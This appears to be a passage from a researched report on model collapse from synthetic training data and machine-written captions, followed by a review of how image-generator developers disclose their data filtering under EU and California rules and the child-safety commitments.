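| Replace the old data | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replace them with a growing synthetic dataset | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Keep all the old data | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Having more data accounts for much of the improvement, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on the error.

The team also trained text-only language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with newly generated ones in every generation increased the error, while adding the new stories to the earlier ones kept it level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment doesn't test how well the models preserve the variety of human writing.

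Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment was less reassuring. They trained a sequence of small image generators on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. When generated faces replaced the earlier training data, the models eventually produced only a single face. When generated faces were added to the earlier data instead, the error still rose, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories. They also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different kind of image model, trained on far fewer images, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

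Keeping all the data also means that each model takes more compute to train than the last. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In five kinds of task, including text-only language modelling, the error rose more than with full accumulation but less than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They also found that a little synthetic data could help when real data were scarce, but any amount increased the error when real data were plentiful.

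Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the realistic case, because older data stays on the internet after a model is trained, and the leading developers already hold large collections of human-made data. This is a good argument, but Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote all three papers that make it, so the papers are not independent assessments. Schaeffer and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the share of available data that is real will eventually approach zero.

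### How 1% synthetic data can cause "strong" collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also study linear regression, and they find that a dataset with as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse, even though the other 99% is real. When there is plenty of data, their formula for the error is approximately

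σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between the answers a model would learn from the synthetic data and the correct ones. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

The table gives the error for σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a value that Dohmatob and colleagues use for very poor synthetic data.

| Examples per input (n/d) | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
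|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 | 0.2600 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | 0.2501 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |

With 100 examples per input, the 1% of generated data makes almost no difference. With a million examples per input, the error is about 100 times higher than with only real data, but it is still tiny. "Collapse" here means the model has stopped improving, though it may still be very good.

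The two results differ mainly in what the researchers hold fixed. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the share of synthetic data and its flaws constant as the dataset grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the number of generations grow, and the errors in their synthetic data arise because each model is trained on limited data, so starting with more real examples would make those errors smaller.

Studies also define collapse differently, and under Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula, error scales worse with accumulated generated data than with real data. After ten generations of accumulation, the dataset is ten times its original size, but the error is 55% higher. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth. So accumulation prevents runaway error, but in this example a developer would do better to train on the original data alone.

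This result does not apply directly to machine-written captions. Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data that differ from the test data as synthetic, whoever produced them. An image generator has to follow detailed prompts, and a good machine caption may be closer to such a prompt than the alt text. In that case, the human-written text would be the source of the mismatch. A captioner also adds details that are missing from the web page, whereas synthetic answers give the regression model no new information.

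The experiments only partly support the theory. Small networks that recognised handwritten digits stopped improving as the synthetic share rose. Synthetic stories slowed the improvement of text-only GPT-2 models, which the team expects to plateau eventually. Poor synthetic data often harmed larger models more, though the theory predicts that this can reverse when a model is very large relative to its dataset.

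Dohmatob and colleagues also tried mixing real data with synthetic data over several rounds, using each new model to generate better synthetic data for the next. This restored the normal benefit of adding data, but in their simulations it did worse than training on the real portion alone. The method also requires the developer to know which data are real, which is hard to tell for images from the web.

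### Checking synthetic data before using them

Many developers check generated data and discard the failures. None of the experiments above were designed to test this practice. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed the effect of such checks in linear regression. A model trained on real data generates answers with some added noise, and a verifier accepts those within a set distance of the truth. The model then trains on the accepted answers.

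Suppose that the correct answer is 10, the model's best guess is 12, and the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 11.

| Noise in the model's answers (standard deviation) | Share accepted | Average accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 17% | 10.04 |

When there is little noise, the few accepted answers cluster near 11, on the side of the model's mistake. More noise spreads them across the whole permitted range, and their average is almost correct. If the verifier is strict enough relative to the noise, repeating the process can then shrink the original error by a constant factor each time, so the model improves instead of collapsing, without any new real answers.

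Too much noise does harm, and a stricter verifier doesn't always help. A very strict verifier rejects so many answers that the model has few left to learn from. When Sheen and Zhou updated only some of the model's parameters, making the verifier stricter first reduced the error and then increased it. If the model's own errors are large compared with the noise, the verifier also tends to accept the cases that the model already handled well.

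The verifier in this analysis never makes a mistake. That is realistic for some kinds of data, such as a rendered page whose exact text the developer knows. Programs that read the text in a photograph can check part of a caption, as Tencent's do for HunyuanImage 3.0. But no program can check whether a generated crowd has the right mixture of faces, because there is no correct mixture for any single picture, so a verifier can approve every image in a dataset that has lost much of its variety.

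### When models train on one another's output

Developers seldom train a model only on its own output. One company's captioning model may describe the photographs used to train another company's image generator, whose pictures then end up on the web. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such arrangements as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. They consider a model collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data.

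In this network, natural data and models that no longer change are stable sources. A model is at risk of collapse if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and any model that trains on its output can collapse too.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six models. Models 1 and 2 never change.

| Model | Trains on output from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | No |
| 4 | Itself | Yes |
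| 5 | 2 and 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | No |

Model 6 trains only on synthetic data but stays stable, because those data come indirectly from stable sources. Model 5 has a stable source but still collapses, because it also trains on output from model 4, whose errors grow with every round. The synthetic share of a model's data is therefore a poor guide to its risk of collapse, which depends more on where those data originally came from.

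This gives some support to recaptioning with a fixed captioner. The image generator will learn some of the captioner's faults, but those faults don't grow from one round to the next. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, so they offer guidance about large neural networks but no guarantee. They also describe what happens after unlimited rounds, whereas a developer may train only a few generations of a product.

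### Ten generations of images and captions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran one of the few experiments on collapse with both images and text. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images and BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to write captions. (Their text names version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, while their tables and settings name version 1.4.)

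In one experiment, researchers started with 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO. In each generation, Stable Diffusion made new images for the original captions, BLIP-2 wrote new captions for the original photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own output. They repeated this for ten generations.

The images became less varied. The variance of their CLIP embeddings fell about four times as fast as it did during fine-tuning on real photographs. But the match between image and caption kept getting closer. Captions mention only part of a scene, and the model gradually stopped drawing the rest, such as background details. A developer who judged the images by CLIP score alone would have thought the model was improving.

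The captions became more varied. By the tenth generation, BLIP-2 used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test images than a version fine-tuned on human captions. The wording grew less grammatical, and the model's next-word predictions became much less certain. Captions matched their images better until the third generation, then gradually worse. Checking for shrinking variance would have missed this decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that photographs vary more than captions do, so training a model to describe them makes its captions more varied.

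#### The drift towards women

Hu and colleagues also used the image generator to produce 100 images of people in each of ten occupations, and a classifier to label each person as male or female. After ten generations, the images had generally shifted towards women, even in occupations where most of the people were initially women. The team had removed gendered examples from the training data for this test, so the captions can't explain the shift.

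The colours had also become more saturated with each generation. The team suspected that this was linked to the change in gender proportions, since the model may associate strong colours with women. When they reduced the saturation of the generated images after every round, the proportions in most occupations moved back towards the original ones.

This is good evidence that colour affected the measurement, but it doesn't show how. The classifier may have been more likely to label a person as female in a brightly coloured picture. Either way, the direction of the drift is unexpected, because women should have become rarer in mostly male occupations if collapse simply wiped out minorities. The drift seems instead to have come from a side effect of training unrelated to how common each group was.

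#### Frozen and changing partners

The team then paired the two models. In one version, a frozen BLIP-2, which received no further training, wrote new captions for Stable Diffusion's images in each round. A frozen Stable Diffusion likewise made new images for BLIP-2's captions. In another version, both models trained on the shared results. The table shows their quality after ten generations. Lower FID and higher BLEU scores are better. BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of human captions.

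| Training data in each generation | Images (FID) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| The same, relabelled by a frozen partner | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models retrained together | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| The model's own output mixed with another frozen model's | 194.2 | 0.071 |
| Only the original model's output | 242.1 | 0.039 |

Pairing a model with a frozen partner helped, but pairing it with one that was still training made results worse. This fits Wu and colleagues' theory, in which a frozen model is a stable source of data and two models that train on each other are not. Mixing in output from a more recent model, FLUX.1 for images and MiniCPM for captions, helped most, though this may also be because these models produced better data.

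The caption results are less certain than the image results because the uncertainty ranges for BLIP-2 with and without relabelling overlap (0.032 ± 0.018 and 0.017 ± 0.012).

Using more computing time for each image also helped. Images made in more than 50 denoising steps scored no better at first, but models trained on them had deteriorated less by the tenth generation.

### Why this says little about pretraining

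The version of Stable Diffusion in the last row of the table trained on the original model's images in every round and never on its own later output, so its errors couldn't feed back into the data. It still ended with an FID of 242.1, only 11 points better than the version with the feedback loop, so most of the poor score must have a cause other than feedback.

Long training on a tiny dataset is a likely cause of the collapse. Each generation had 2,000 training steps with 8 images per step, so the model went through the same 1,000 images 16 times per generation and 160 times in total. Stable Diffusion's original training set was more than 100,000 times larger. The experiment also used images of 256 by 256 pixels, half the width and height that the model normally produces. The scores are hard to compare with those in other studies because the team calculated them on groups of only 200 images,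 and FID tends to be much higher with small samples.

Hu and colleagues argue that their results extend to continued pretraining because they updated all the models' weights. That makes the experiment more like pretraining, but several larger differences remain. In pretraining, a developer uses millions of different images, keeps real photographs in the mixture, filters the generated ones and usually goes through the data only a few times. A model trained from random weights also has no earlier abilities to lose. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when a company repeatedly fine-tunes a product on the product's own output.

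Direct evidence on pretraining is limited to small models. When Aubin and colleagues trained a small generator only on generated images, its output became clearly less diverse after one round, but nobody ran further rounds. Many developers remove AI-generated web images anyway, mostly because of faults that appear after a single round of such training.

### How quickly rare cases disappear

Total collapse would take a very long time with large datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a model that simply memorises how often each item occurs and is then replaced by one trained on samples from it. The expected number of generations until only one item is left is proportional to

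D × H

where D is the number of samples per generation and H is the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. Web datasets have so many items and so much variety that, taken literally, the formula allows trillions of generations before anyone would notice the start of total collapse.

Rare items disappear much sooner than common ones. If an item occurs k times in a large dataset, the chance that the next generation contains no copy of it is about e⁻ᵏ, and once it is gone, it can't return. The same calculation applies to later generations.

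| Copies in the real data | Chance of having disappeared after 1 generation | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

These figures assume that each generation replaces the last, so they exaggerate the danger for a developer who keeps the real data. They also assume that every item is separate, but a neural network can often reconstruct a rare item from more common ones. On the other hand, developers usually adjust image generators to favour typical, attractive pictures, which removes unusual ones faster than random sampling does.

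The effect on safety depends on which rare items are lost. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that losing them could disproportionately harm marginalised groups. They don't test this, but it is a reasonable inference from the bell curve and from the lost glasses in the face experiment. A model has fewer examples to learn from when a group appears in few photographs, or when a common group appears in an unusual role. The gender drift that Hu and colleagues measured suggests that the actual changes may depend on an incidental feature such as colour, so a developer would have to measure them for each group.

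Rare harms raise a similar concern, though this is also an inference. Friedrich and colleagues' original dataset had only about 200 self-harm images. In the simple model above, self-harm as a whole would easily survive ten generations, but a form of it shown in only five images would have a 42% chance of disappearing. It may even be an advantage if an image generator stops producing such pictures, but it is a problem if the same data train the CLIP model or captioner behind a safety filter, because the filter then has to recognise something no longer in the training data.

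Recaptioning could have this effect without any generated images. Suppose a captioner describes a rare sign of abuse as an ordinary bruise, and the next captioner trains on that description. The photograph is still in the dataset, but its caption no longer identifies the abuse. Average scores would barely change, since such pictures are a tiny part of any general test. A developer could detect the loss by testing every new captioner and filter on a fixed set of real, human-labelled examples of rare harms that is kept out of training.

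## What do developers disclose, and what must they disclose?

The teams that built the DataComp and MONET datasets published their removal rates, but companies that sell image generators rarely do. EU law has required these companies to summarise their training data since August 2025, and California has a similar rule. Neither law requires the figures an outsider would need to judge a filter.

### What the EU form covers

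The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, one that can perform many different tasks) to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is free and open-source. Providers fill in a standard form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and must publish it by the day the model reaches the EU market. The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

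Providers report the amount of each kind of data by ticking one of three ranges. The top range for images is "more than 1 billion". Providers count what remains after filtering and deduplication, so a reader can't work out how much they removed.

In section 2.5, providers state whether they created synthetic data for training, what kind, and with which models. If a generating model is on the market, they name it and link to its summary where one exists. If a model is unreleased, they describe it in general terms, and describe its training data only if people need that information to exercise their legal rights.

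In section 3.2 of the form, providers describe in general terms how they keep illegal content out of the data. The Commission mentions blocklists, keywords and classifiers as possible measures, and CSAM, terrorist content and unauthorised copyrighted material as possible targets. It calls such measures "advisable" and does not ask for details that would reveal trade secrets. The form has no questions about legal pornography, violence or duplicates, so it leaves out much of what developers filter.

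The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included companies that had not published the form. A company that does not answer a second request risks a fine.

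By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one, including two video generators, Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2.

### Machine-written captions don't count

The Commission defines synthetic data more narrowly than most researchers do. Section 2.5 covers training a model directly on another model's output, but it leaves out the use of AI "to clean or enrich data". One of the Commission's examples of enriching data is writing text descriptions of images.

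If a developer takes a billion real photographs and replaces every caption with machine-written text, half of each training pair is synthetic. The developer can still truthfully answer "No" to the question about synthetic data, and may mention the captions in a box for optional comments.

The exclusion is reasonable for copyright, one of the form's main purposes, because a new caption doesn't change who owns the photograph. But it leaves a large gap for safety, since a captioner's errors and stereotypes can end up in the finished model.

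Generated images can also go unreported in section 2.5 if they come from a public dataset. For example, a developer who trained on MONET would report the whole dataset, including its generated images, with the other public datasets.

### What Black Forest Labs discloses about FLUX 3

Black Forest Labs put FLUX 3, which generates images and video, on the EU market on 16 July 2026. Version 1.0 of the model's summary, Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is dated 1 August, about two weeks after the Commission's deadline.

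The company ticked the top range for both images (more than 1 billion) and video (more than 1 million hours). It ran no web crawlers. It obtained data from public datasets, private suppliers and customers who had not opted out.

It also trained on images and video generated by its FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and internal FLUX models. It says it used this output "selectively as part of the training data mix" for fine-tuning, safety research and capability development. It doesn't disclose what share of the total the generated images make up, or how many of them went into pretraining.

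Readers also can't trace those images to their sources. The company doesn't describe what data it trained its internal models on, and AIAL found no summary for any of the four versions of FLUX.2. The first FLUX.1 models came out in 2024, so their summaries are not due until August 2027.

The company's answers on captions show the effect of the Commission's definition. The company describes its text data as mainly collections of captions for images and video, but did not tick "text" as a kind of synthetic data. People may have written the captions, or models may have written them and the company didn't have to report it under that definition.

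The company states that its public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering". It also uses filters to reduce personal information. When asked about illegal content, it says it follows the law and best practice through "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" and links to a general policy, but its answer does not mention CSAM or lists of known illegal files. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which California law requires, also presents deduplication as a step against harmful and illegal content, although deduplication removes only copies.

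Providers must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of a given kind, and the company entered "N/a". If that means no dataset exceeded 3%, the company must have used at least 34 public datasets for each kind of data, since 33 datasets of 3% or less can't add up to 100%. It names only one of them, Egocentric-100K.

An outsider still can't learn what counts as unsafe, which thresholds the company chose, how many images it removed or how many harmful ones its filters miss. OpenAI published some of these figures for DALL·E 2 in 2022.

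### How AIAL grades the summaries

AIAL scores each summary for transparency and usefulness. A summary is transparent if its answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct. It is useful if the people affected can find it, understand how the developer trained the model, and act on what they learn.

AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) gave the summary 76% for transparency (a B) and 59% for usefulness (a C). It gave the section on data processing, which covers illegal content, 75% for transparency but only 22% for usefulness.

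Most large companies did worse. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 got a C+ and a D+, Meta's Muse Image a C and a D+, and Midjourney's image and video models a D and a D+. Bria's did best among image generators, with a B+ and an A+. Bria trains on licensed pictures and, according to a summary that Getty Images publishes, relies on suppliers to guarantee that their images are human-made and contain nothing harmful. Bria can hold a supplier responsible for breaking that guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't measure how many AI-generated or harmful images got through.

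Some of the faults AIAL found are basic. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a measure against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's section on illegal content for its Grok models doesn't mention removing CSAM. At that time, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

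The grades mainly reflect how well a company filled in the form. FLUX 3 got full marks for its public data sources although its developer named only one dataset, and 89% for transparency about synthetic and other data although the developer gave no amounts. Even from a perfect score, a reader could not learn whether a filter catches 60% or 99% of harmful images.

### The child-safety commitments

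The commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised in 2024 are voluntary, but they are more specific about training data than the EU form. Eleven companies have joined, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to detect and remove CSAM from their training data, report confirmed cases, and address the risk of having pictures of children alongside adult sexual content.

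Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the companies' own accounts of their first year. Thorn did not check any of them.

Google reported that it matches hashes and runs child-safety classifiers at several stages. In 2025 it found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing training data and reported them to NCMEC. Meta filters its datasets except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms with standard protections. Meta decides whether a platform qualifies by considering factors such as the platform's terms of use and public statements, so Meta's protection depends partly on other companies' claims.

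Mistral AI reported checking 100% of its datasets. Portnoff and Simpson point out that this figure refers to a general filter for nudity, which may miss CSAM with unusual characteristics as well as sexualised pictures of clothed children. Mistral declined to disclose how well its classifiers perform.

Only Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, described separating pictures of children from sexual content. It said that its detectors for sexual content are about 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age are less accurate. Mistral's removal of all nudity should have a similar effect if the filter works.

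Thorn also offered to compare each company's actions with its promises. The published comparisons on training data cover only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, and the first two don't train their own models. Thorn saw no gap for any of the three.

### Statements side by side

The table compares the FLUX 3 summary, the training-data passage in *ChatGPT Images 2.5* (the system card for OpenAI's image generator), and the answers four companies gave to Thorn. A dash means the statement doesn't address the subject. The four companies were answering questions about child safety, so a dash in their rows doesn't mean they do nothing about that subject.

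| Developer | Sexual content | CSAM | Personal data | Duplicates | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Unspecified "safety filtering" | Removes "illegal or harmful content" | Filters to reduce it | Removes them | Images and video from FLUX models |
| OpenAI | Classifiers to "prevent or reduce" it | Same classifiers cover sexual content involving minors | Filters to reduce it | – | – |
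| Google | – | Hash matching and classifiers | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | Filters most datasets | – | – | – |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity | Nudity filter and excluded websites | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | General filter on images from web crawls | Was setting up hash matching | – | – | – |

Anthropic's answers cover the year to March 2025, when its models could read images but not generate them. None of the statements in the table gives an error rate. OpenAI is unusually frank in acknowledging, in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, that some personal information may remain in its data.

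It can also be hard to tell which model a statement covers. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that its answers on the types and amounts of data apply to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary for several versions only if the content would be identical.

Voluntary technical reports can go much further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model for coding and reasoning, which the company Reflection pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report is more than 130 pages long and has separate parts on selecting web pages, code and PDFs, on deduplication, and on child-safety policies and tests. But its main safety figures are for the finished model, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. They don't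 show how much the choice of pretraining data contributed to these results.

### Why companies withhold detail

The Commission deliberately lets companies keep their exact mixture of sources and their methods of selecting data confidential, officially to protect trade secrets. Those methods have commercial value because better selection can improve a model without extra computing power.

Secrecy can also protect people, as it did when LAION concealed which of the links it removed were suspected CSAM. Companies probably also withhold information because they fear lawsuits, though they don't give this as a reason. AIAL found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in court cases over AI training.

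Open Future, a policy group that proposed its own version of the form, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges. In December 2025, the group's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries for their new models. All three have since published some, probably in part because they could soon be fined.

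More disclosure isn't always useful. A count of suspected CSAM without context, for example, can badly mislead, as Amazon's million reports did. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares these transparency laws to nutrition labels, which have policy problems of their own.

Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates than to withhold the data mixture. A company could publish the share of images its safety filter removed, along with the filter's recall and precision on a labelled sample, without revealing its data sources or how it mixed them. For CSAM, it could report how many files it compared with hash lists and how many matches reviewers confirmed. A competitor would learn little from these numbers.

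### The legal obstacle to testing

Even complete information about the data would not establish whether a model can generate CSAM. The direct test is to try to generate it, which is a crime in the United States. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that federal law forbids this even for testing a safety system, which limits how the company can examine its own models.

Companies therefore run only limited tests. Google has written more than 19,000 prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 responses to them in 2024, but only "to the extent legally permissible". It did not give Thorn a failure rate. Outside testers face the same legal limits, and they also need the company's permission to test closed models at scale.

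A new EU ban on AI systems that generate CSAM was due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The ban gives companies a stronger reason to test their systems, but it doesn't by itself make the tests legal.

In November 2025, the British government took a more direct approach, proposing an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate this material. Kale and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the United States.
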